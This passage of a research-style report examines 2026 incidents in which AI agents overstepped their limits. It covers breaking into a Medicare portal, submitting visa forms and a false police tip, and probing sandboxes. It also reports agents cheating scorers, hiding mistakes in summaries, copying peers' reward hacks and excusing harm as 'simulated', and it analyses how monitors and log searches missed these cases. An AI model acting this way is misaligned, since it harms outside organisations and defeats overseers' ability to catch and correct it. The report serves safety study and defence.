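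Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal early on the morning of 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). According to OpenAI's notification, the model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

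OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or arranged a way to return. The government said there was no sign of a wider compromise. The damage seems to have been small, but the model did gain access, and creating even a harmless file goes well beyond looking up a statistic.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the models had used government websites "in ways they were not directed to", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports. That is accurate but omits the incentive the evaluation created. Rewarding an agent for the right answer directs it towards that answer and, unless someone sets limits, gives it a reason to treat a refusal as one more obstacle. OpenAI came closer to this explanation in an earlier statement,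 in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, when it said the models were trying to look up answers when they took unintended actions.

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the intrusion in June. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began reviewing its past training and evaluation runs. It found the intrusion on 11 August and informed Services Australia on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the total delay at 84 days. OpenAI took 54 of those days to find the intrusion and the other 30 to inform the agency. It attributed the 30-day delay to validating and investigating the facts.

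The warning went to an email address meant for security tips from the public. Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. They took nine days in all to inform the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, Australian time. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), he said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect it.

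Kwon told the inquiry that the breach was accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. If breaking in took no great skill, many other models could do it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that after OpenAI began monitoring training runs in real time, it reported a further intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing similar involving Australian government sites.

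### Visa forms and a false tip

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the effects as minimal.

Anthropic did not name the sites, but reporters soon identified some of them. Willison quotes a New York Times report in which two people with knowledge of the matter said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the State Department's website. All 20 were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

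That month, Fortune and The Business Times reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the submission, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

These cases needed no hacking skill. A public form accepts whatever people send, and a site that collects tips about murders can hardly demand proof of identity first. If the tip had got through, its content might have led a detective to spend days on it or put an innocent person under suspicion. Two months is a long time for such a mistake to go uncorrected, since only Anthropic could have known that the tip came from a model.

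Haiku 4.5 is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and was far from its most capable in July. Any model that can fill in a form can submit a false one, and weaker models may be more prone to this error if they are worse at recognising what a form is for. Open access may therefore be unsafe even for weaker models, although AISI's account might suggest otherwise. A campaign of fake identities does seem to require a more capable model, because it takes planning.

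### A boundary around uses

Even a sandbox that worked perfectly would not have prevented any of these actions, because someone had decided to let the agents reach the sites. A list of permitted sites has the same limitation, as the table shows.

| What the task could reasonably involve | What an agent did through the same access |
|---|---|
| Downloading a tool from GitHub | Proposed malicious code to a project on GitHub |
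| Reading a wiki page | Left test answers for other agents on a wiki page |
| Looking up published Medicare statistics | Made the server behind the statistics carry out its instructions |
| Reading a public page that contains a form | Submitted the form |

The important boundary is the one between the two columns, which separates uses of a site rather than sites. If a task needs s sites and an agent can take k kinds of action on each, permission by site allows s × k combinations, though the task may need only s. With 50 sites and ten kinds of action, that is 500 combinations when 50 may be enough.

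Developers first have to tell agents what is off limits. AISI's prompts did not rule out inventing people, so its agents had to infer from their training that they shouldn't. But stating a limit is not enough by itself. OpenAI's agents posted thousands of times despite the ban on posting, and they discussed ways around it, which suggests that they had at least encountered the restriction.

Someone also has to monitor what agents do. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages over several weeks. This may be partly because improper requests are rare among ordinary ones. If 100 of a million web requests are improper, and a monitor judges 99 per cent of both proper and improper requests correctly, it flags 99 improper requests and about 10,000 proper ones. Only about 1 alert in 100 is then real, and staff will soon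 stop reading them carefully. A cruder monitor that checks, for example, whether an agent submitted a form or signed in anywhere should raise far fewer false alarms in research tasks, because those tasks seldom require either.

A monitor has to be designed for the access that the agent already has. In August, Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks an action and alerts a person when a model probes or tries to escape its test environment, or unexpectedly gets onto the internet. This is well suited to the failures in Irregular's exercises. But an agent that submits a form through a connection its operators gave it has not escaped, and its internet access is expected, so the classifier might not flag it.

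Enforcement means that an improper request fails even if nobody is watching. Giving agents stored copies of web pages achieves this for tasks that only involve reading, but the agents can't see live content. Stored copies would have been enough for many of the questions that OpenAI's agents took to the wikis, but perhaps not for the one about medical spending if the portal generated its figures on request. For tasks that need the live web, a gate could allow ordinary reading and hold every submission until a person approves it, although the wikis show that such a gate can misclassify writing as reading.

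In October, Anthropic took the blunter measure of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents an agent from filing a visa application, but it also prevents evaluators from observing how agents behave on the real web, where Claude's users will expect it to work.

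## Reviews of logs: how often it happened and how it came to light

Measuring how often containment fails requires counting the runs in which it held as well. Developers can try to do this because they store transcripts of their models' commands, the results and usually the models' written reasoning. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, it and several other organisations reviewed their transcripts.

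The searches rely on automated classifiers because there are too many transcripts for people to read. In the largest search, Anthropic first ran a simple scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. A model then read the flagged transcripts, and people examined the cases that still looked serious.

### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic began its first review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in six of them Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems:

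6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 1 in 23,500.

This is consistent with Irregular's estimate of fewer than 1 incident in 10,000 advanced simulations. Some of the evidence had been in storage since April, and finding it took about a day once someone looked. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The count was incomplete. To save time, Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The missing set contained the January incident with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to four incidents in seven runs.

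Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to hacking, training runs, and the logs of agents that other agents had launched. The first stage passed 9.2 million of them, about 2%, to the second. Claude read these because a person spending a minute on each would need about 85 working years. The search turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

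Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. This rate is lower than 1 in 23,500 because the larger total includes millions of transcripts in which the model had no reason to attack anything, not because Claude became safer between the two searches. Neither rate measures how likely a model is to break in when a hacking test is accidentally online. Calculating that would require dividing by the number of runs in which a connection was open.

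The Next Web comments that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that companies have a legal duty to report an incident only once they know about it. The first point is probably true of the second search, but a search of 141,006 runs found the first three incidents, and a much smaller company could probably do that.

### Why AISI's rate is so much higher

AISI's rate of 10 in 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's July rate. The two rates are not comparable, mainly because AISI had given every agent open internet access. If 1 in 1,000 of Anthropic's runs had an open connection, only 141 runs were exposed, and six break-ins among them would be a rate of about 4 per cent, half of AISI's. The 1 in 1,000 is an invented figure, used to show how much of the gap could come from the difference in internet access alone.

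The two organisations also counted different events. AISI counted any unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, so its count included the malicious code that a maintainer refused. Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into a real system.

AISI's sample was also narrow. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that all 122 runs came from a single evaluation, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* describes the task as close to impossible. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 of its older transcripts. A rate from those transcripts would be easier to compare with Anthropic's, although the difference in internet access would remain.

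### Tasks that no model had solved

OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning, actions and final answers from millions of past training and evaluation runs to investigate why its agents had gone outside their bounds.

One finding concerns the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no model has solved. They make up 22 per cent of the test, yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from them. Task for task, an unsolved one was about 47 times as likely to come up:

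(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Agents with impossible tasks may have taken part more often because they had more reason to look for another way out. They also kept working after other agents had finished, so they had more time to come across the board. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to compare agents that had worked equally long on solved and unsolved tasks.

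The review also found that, in one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, probing of infrastructure outside the task became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious communication, such as passing data to one another, rose sharply.

OpenAI gives an example of how training can encourage this. It told an agent to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator powers, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. The scoring software recorded a success, so training reinforced the method.

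OpenAI chose this training run because of what the model later did, so the trend may not hold for its other models. OpenAI also already knew about the attack when it searched the logs, and looked for similar behaviour. This makes the count more complete, but it doesn't show how much a monitor without that knowledge would have caught at the time.

In September, OpenAI published six further reports of unexpected behaviour. One described how some of the summaries that a model writes so that it can continue a long task contained instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct from the user. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*, OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15 per cent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 per cent for the later GPT-6 Astra. That is about an eightfold drop, provided that the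 monitor worked equally well on both models. OpenAI warned that the six reports describe individual cases and do not measure how often its models misbehave.

### Anthropic's audit of its training tasks

Anthropic had begun looking for faulty tasks before the summer's incidents. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, each a task with its tools and scoring, faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of those in use for problems such as broken tasks, wrong settings and scoring that a model could cheat, and reinstated them only after repairs.

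The 10 per cent is a share of environments and doesn't measure how often models misbehaved in them. A faulty environment might appear in a great many training episodes or very few. Adding a human reader doesn't guarantee that a search gets the right answer. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

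Anthropic later reported that in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, or 1 in 4,000, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These episodes were concentrated in tasks that used a computer's graphical interface, and in some of them a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that its surroundings were simulated in these episodes, but it had formed a similar, false belief in the PyPI incident.

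A broader classifier looked for episodes in which a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it. For Mythos 5, the rate fell from 3.4 per cent early in training to 2.0 per cent late in training. Anthropic did not see the increase that OpenAI saw, but the two companies measured different behaviour.

The spring work also showed that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because it could teach a model to keep its real reasoning out of the transcripts that reviewers read.

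### Who noticed first

The table lists the main incidents from January to July 2026 that affected outside organisations. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates all the cases in Irregular's tests to May. This matches Google's account but not all of Anthropic's, so the starting dates for OpenAI's and Meta's cases with Irregular are less certain than the others.

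| Incident | Began | First noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 enters a stranger's machine | January | August, by Anthropic in a search of transcripts | September |
| Three other Claude models enter real systems | April at the earliest | 24 July, by Anthropic in a search of transcripts | 30 July |
| Gemini enters three companies' systems | May | Late July, by Irregular | 18 September |
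| OpenAI model breaks into a real website in Irregular's test | Probably May | Late July, by Irregular | 4 August |
| Meta model attacks another company | Probably May | Late July, by Irregular | 5 August |
| Agents flood RubyGems | May | May, by its maintainers, as spam | May; link to OpenAI in September |
| OpenAI agents post on a German wiki | May | 2 June, by a moderator, as spam | 4 September |
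| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August, by OpenAI in a search of past runs | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's part on 21 July |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September, by Anthropic in a search of transcripts | 9 October |
| Agents act against outsiders in AISI's test | 25 July | 28 July, by AISI's general security monitoring | 4 August |

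None of the 11 cases first came to light through monitoring that the developer had built to catch agents leaving their bounds. The developers found four by searching old records, Irregular reported three, and people defending the affected sites noticed another three. The remaining case set off a general security alarm at AISI. OpenAI's alert of 19 July also came from an ordinary security tool, several days after Hugging Face had noticed the attack.

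Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A hypothetical 10 per cent sample would have had about a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six runs found in July.

Most of these discoveries began with Hugging Face's alarm. It led to OpenAI's disclosure, which prompted Anthropic's search and OpenAI's own review. Irregular told Google about the Gemini break-ins after learning of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Sabin reports that Irregular told the other laboratories in late July. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, seven of the 11 cases might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

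Searching old records is slow even when it works. AISI's alarm came three days into its test, but OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion and Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

The time OpenAI took to discover the incidents in its six September reports also varies widely. One model used somebody's exposed access key on 15 May, and OpenAI found out ten days later. Another model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery of that case to 25 May 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates what appears to be the same case to October 2025. If so, it went unnoticed for about seven months.

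### Google's decision not to publish

Google knew about its three break-ins for about seven weeks before confirming them in response to a newspaper's questions. It said it had seen no need for a public statement because the model had caused no damage.

Jack Cable, head of the security company Corridor, disagreed. In News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), he says the underlying problem is that models are going out of bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks.

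Google's rule leaves out every near miss, meaning an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. That would be reasonable if the only purpose of disclosure were to warn victims, but it works badly for anyone trying to learn how often containment fails. Near misses are usually more common than disasters, and other developers can learn from them without anyone being hurt. If Anthropic and OpenAI had followed the same rule, several of the milder cases in the table might never have become public.

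### What a search can miss

Anthropic's second search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked, but four cases are a weak test. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. Known cases may also be easier to find, because the people who design the search know what they look like.

The classifiers also have weaknesses. Anthropic ran an existing monitor, built to review transcripts after the fact, on three of the incidents. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the case. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and gave the monitor only the commands and their results, it flagged about half of the actions.

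Removing the reasoning does not always help, though. The monitor would have caught the internal research model mainly because that model wrote down, in its reasoning, the harm it had caused. Reviewers would do better to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and examine the cases where the results differ.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the AISI incident and warned that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that its environment is not real.

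A search's results also depend on what its designers decide to look for. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the false police tip and the other cases Anthropic disclosed in October came out of the transcript reviews it had started in July. But Anthropic discovered them only in late September, after it had published the results of the 481 million transcript search. The October cases do not contradict those results, which ruled out only cases of similar or greater severity, because Anthropic considers them much milder. That judgement is questionable for at least one case. Search Engine Journal describes how Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to run its own commands there, which is not obviously less serious than guessing a password.

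Some records may be incomplete or missing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges between Claude and outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting responsible turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers had no list of suspicious exchanges and would have had to go back to the raw transcripts, which is possible only if a developer has kept them.

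Outsiders can fill some of the gaps, because websites keep their own visitor records. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents, presumably OpenAI's. Such records do not depend on a developer's classifiers or willingness to publish, but they rarely prove who sent the agent.

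### Incident databases

Two public databases collect cases from many companies. One of them, the AI Incident Database, lists the Meta case as *Incident 1649*. The entry draws on three press reports and is dated 5 August, when Meta confirmed the case, instead of the day of the attack. The January incident with Claude Opus 4.6 is similarly listed under September. A chart of these entries by date would show a surge in late summer because that is when the incidents were announced.

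The database's editors linked the Meta and Anthropic cases, which is useful because the companies disclosed them separately. The database's automatic matching did less well for the Meta case. It suggested an incident in which a warehouse robot had punctured a can of bear spray.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news reports. In OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, the software classified the attack as a disruption of critical infrastructure, a debatable label for a platform that hosts AI models. A notice on each entry says that the entry does not represent the OECD's official views. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), the entry on Claude, is dated 1 September and covers only three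 organisations because Anthropic had not yet disclosed the January case.

Both databases make it easier to find related cases, but they cannot show how often such cases occur because they are collections of case reports. They also depend on what becomes public, so neither could have listed the Gemini break-ins before a newspaper started asking about them.

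## Experiments: why the models crossed the line and what would have stopped them

When the first cases became public in July, commentators disagreed about whether the test environments or the models had failed. The answer affects what developers should repair, because closing a connection doesn't make a reckless model any less reckless elsewhere, and improving that model's behavior leaves the connection open to the next one.

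### The environment or the model

Many security practitioners blamed the environment. In Cyber Daily, Egon Rinderer, an executive at the software company NinjaOne, wrote that OpenAI had switched off its classifiers inside a sandbox that had a path to the outside. Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents' access to the package server, which provided that path, was "entirely unnecessary". SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that the lessons of the attack are old ones, such as isolating whatever runs code, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some experts thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology.

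The writer Cal Newport went further, blaming OpenAI's sloppiness and arguing that systems taking ExploitGym are designed to get around network restrictions and break into servers. But ExploitGym's rules allowed each agent to use only one specified flaw, and METR found that the agents knew this.

In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, says the agent had not gone rogue, because it did what OpenAI asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, answers that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to finish the task. He does not excuse the sandbox's failure either, and says a company building such systems has to be able to contain them.

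In July, Anthropic called its cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model). By the end of August, it had added two faults in the models themselves to its explanation. In its September assessment, Anthropic calls these biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to justify an action, and recklessness, which means a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, because it had relied on what Claude said it believed.

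The critics of the sandboxes are right that these attacks needed a route to the internet. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. To find out how much the models contributed, researchers have to change either the model or its situation while holding the other constant.

### Rerunning the incidents with changes

Anthropic cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. Another Claude model usually simulated the replies from outside systems. A weakness of this method is that the model starts with a long history of its own questionable actions, which may lead it to keep acting the same way.

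The company first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. It showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output from the PyPI incident separately, and they judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1 per cent that way. Part of this gap must come from the question, since nobody had asked the original model to judge each piece, and for 27 per cent of them it did not address whether the system was real. But it described the other 72 per cent as part of a simulation, which is hard to explain by an inability to recognise a real system.

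Anthropic then edited the record just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package. When the record contained stronger signs that the systems were real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent. Its behaviour hardly changed, and it still acted outside its sandbox about 45 per cent of the time.

If the model had been acting on a sincere false belief, so much more doubt should have made it more careful. But "might be real" could mean a small chance, which a model might think worth taking. Anthropic tested something close to this by asking Mythos 5 why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of real harm. The model withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

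A plain statement that the machine was live on the public internet did work. In every rerun that included this statement, the model gave up its original way of publishing the package, although in 22 per cent of them it looked for a simulated way instead.

Instructions helped only briefly. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time after three more turns of its own activity. In July, Anthropic had suggested that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. This result makes that less certain for a run of nearly 1,900 actions, though a rule at the start of the task might have stopped the model from setting out in that direction.

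The other two models responded to different changes. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was a real company, so a record showing that the business was years old made little difference. The model acted against the site in about 69 per cent of reruns without the record and 67 per cent with it. A notice from the site that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read data and did not change anything. When a note from the operator prohibited access, the model stopped completely. Its mistake was mainly about permission, which it had barely considered. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, the model always conceded that nobody had.

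The internal research model had looked like the best behaved of the three because it stopped on recognising a real company. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If each further ten actions gave it a fresh chance of the same size, it would have about a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions:

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent in this way. If they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

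Permission to quit helped this model most. Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every rerun, the model then quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When it was given the same option after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. Permission to quit therefore seems to work best when a model receives it before it starts looking for another route.

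Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity with tools that translate it into words. In 19 per cent of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, one tool's output suggested that the model was representing the environment as real. Such tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive. The reruns are better evidence because they measure what the model did.

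### Different models in one situation

For its other experiments, Anthropic built simulated scenarios from scratch. An automated auditor, itself a model, simulates the tested model's surroundings and tries to bring out bad behaviour. The first scenario is a capture-the-flag exercise that cannot be solved within its stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into an outsider's system. The second scenario involves ordinary programming work that the model cannot finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face.

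The table gives the share of runs in which each model misbehaved. The first column of results is based on 150 runs.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted sandbox escape | Attacked the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
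| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Every model faced the same kind of broken task, so the spread from 12 to 82 per cent in the hacking exercise is strong evidence that the choice of model matters. Anthropic's newest models do much better than Mythos 5, as the company emphasises, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better in this exercise than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 therefore looks more like an unusually bad model than part of a steady improvement. The trend is clearer for sandbox escapes. Anthropic's own figures show Sonnet 4.6 trying to escape more often than Mythos 5, although the company says Mythos 5 was the worst of its production models across all the replications.

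Behaviour also depended on the details of the situation. In a separate experiment, Anthropic put newer models into the earlier incidents just before the harmful step. Opus 5 always held back where Mythos 5 had committed to the package, but almost never held back where the internal research model had turned to its neighbours' machines.

The absolute rates mean less than the differences between models, because the auditor was trying to provoke misconduct and nobody knows how often a deployed model faces an impossible task with unclear permission. A more serious problem is that in every run where a model did severe harm, it had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way.

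For the two newest models, which did severe harm only when they said the environment was simulated, the rate is a product:

P(harm) = P(thinks it is fake) × P(harm | thinks it is fake).

To take invented numbers, suppose a model does harm in 32 per cent of simulated runs because it thinks the environment is fake in 40 per cent of them and does harm in 80 per cent of those. If it would mistake the real internet for a simulation only 1 per cent of the time, its risk there is 0.8 per cent. If it would make that mistake 40 per cent of the time, its risk there is 32 per cent. The simulation gives the same result in both cases because it never presents the model with a real system. Only the incidents did that, and Mythos 5 mistook the real system for a simulation.

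### A model trained on faulty tasks

Anthropic suspected that faulty training tasks had contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained an Opus-class model in 80 real training environments where a model had cheated before or where reviewers had found that cheating was possible. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would do potentially harmful things to get them.

In the tests that followed, another model simulated the result of every action. The mistrained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked the simulated systems of its developer and outsiders. It also tampered with the software that scored it, gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader would reward this, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the same model before the extra training and on several of its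 public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree.

In the simplified Hugging Face scenario, the agent had an impossible task and had read that exploiting an unrelated weakness would not count. It could find notes from other agents explaining how to attack. Anthropic made the technical steps easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. The mistrained model, a variant of Opus 4.8, carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, and none of the eight production models did.

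The experiment compared a model with itself before training, which is a good way to isolate a cause. It shows that training on tasks open to cheating can make a model willing to attack outsiders, but not that such training caused the incidents. Anthropic concentrated 80 faulty environments in one model's training, whereas its spring review flagged a little over 10 per cent of the environments in its normal mix. The theory also doesn't easily explain the results for Mythos 5, which did severe harm in 82 per cent of the hacking exercises but never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Either the two scenarios bring out different faults, or the Hugging Face simulation is too artificial to bring out the fault Mythos 5 has.

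The zeros also don't rule out a low attack rate. The error bar on the 38 per cent figure runs from about 26 to 52 per cent, which suggests roughly 50 runs. A model that attacked in 5 per cent of cases would still have about an 8 per cent chance of making no attacks in 50 runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a low rate could produce many attacks.

Simulated tools also have the limit that Bird and Layzell saw in simulated circuits: they are unlikely to include things like the forgotten wiki or the odd package server function that real agents found. They can help show whether a model will cross a boundary the designers set, but they are a poor way to find places where the designers failed to set one.

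Anthropic found more direct evidence in Mythos 5's training history. It had trained one version with some early tasks meant to teach the model its limits, for example by making a task impossible and rewarding the model only for accepting failure. It trained a second version without these tasks. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable and its scores on safety tests were only slightly worse. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake.

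A later experiment supports that judgement. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved halfway through training and trained it further on a wider range of such tasks. It then ran 12 scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning and graded the results from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the copy trained on the wider range of tasks about 2.8. Better training therefore reduced the fault but did not remove it, and Anthropic still has not found the root cause.

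### When agents can see each other's work

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved one agent working alone, but OpenAI's agents worked alongside other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how the presence of other agents affects an agent's behavior. He ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on six leading models, and before each one he published his predictions or at least recorded them in writing.

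The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade any trick to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Writing code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected counted as cheating.

In the first experiments, which all used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Other agents worked in teams and could open a file that showed their teammates' code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

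A developer who tested this model one agent at a time might expect about 7 per cent of a team to cheat. In a team of 16, though, the chance that at least one agent cheats in the first round would be

1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 0.69.

If everyone then sees that cheat marked as accepted, roughly two thirds of agents would cheat in the next round, averaged over many teams. This calculation uses Vaid's rates but simplifies his teams. In his actual teams, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. He traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

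In one experiment, agents saw the same cheat with different labels, to separate the influence of approval from that of seeing a method that works. They copied it far more often when it was marked as accepted, but most copied it even when it was marked as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw them still cheated. A cheat can therefore keep influencing other agents after it is caught if they can still read the record of it.

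In networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, cheating spread from a single planted cheater. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept overall cheating at 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent without them. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate test, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning when the cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 20 per cent when it had no label.

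These results fit what METR found on OpenAI's message board, where one agent justified continuing partly on the grounds that its peers were doing the same. They also cast some doubt on the zeros in Anthropic's Hugging Face scenario. Vaid's agents copied a cheat written by a real agent in 48 of 84 cases, but one written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. Notes prepared for a simulation may therefore be less persuasive than messages from agents actually working on the same problem.

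Passing a faulty programming test is very different from breaking into a company, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of his experiments. The effect also varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more readily than an OpenAI model, so neither company's models are reliably immune. Still, a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to its behaviour in a group.

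### Testing safeguards on incidents that have already happened

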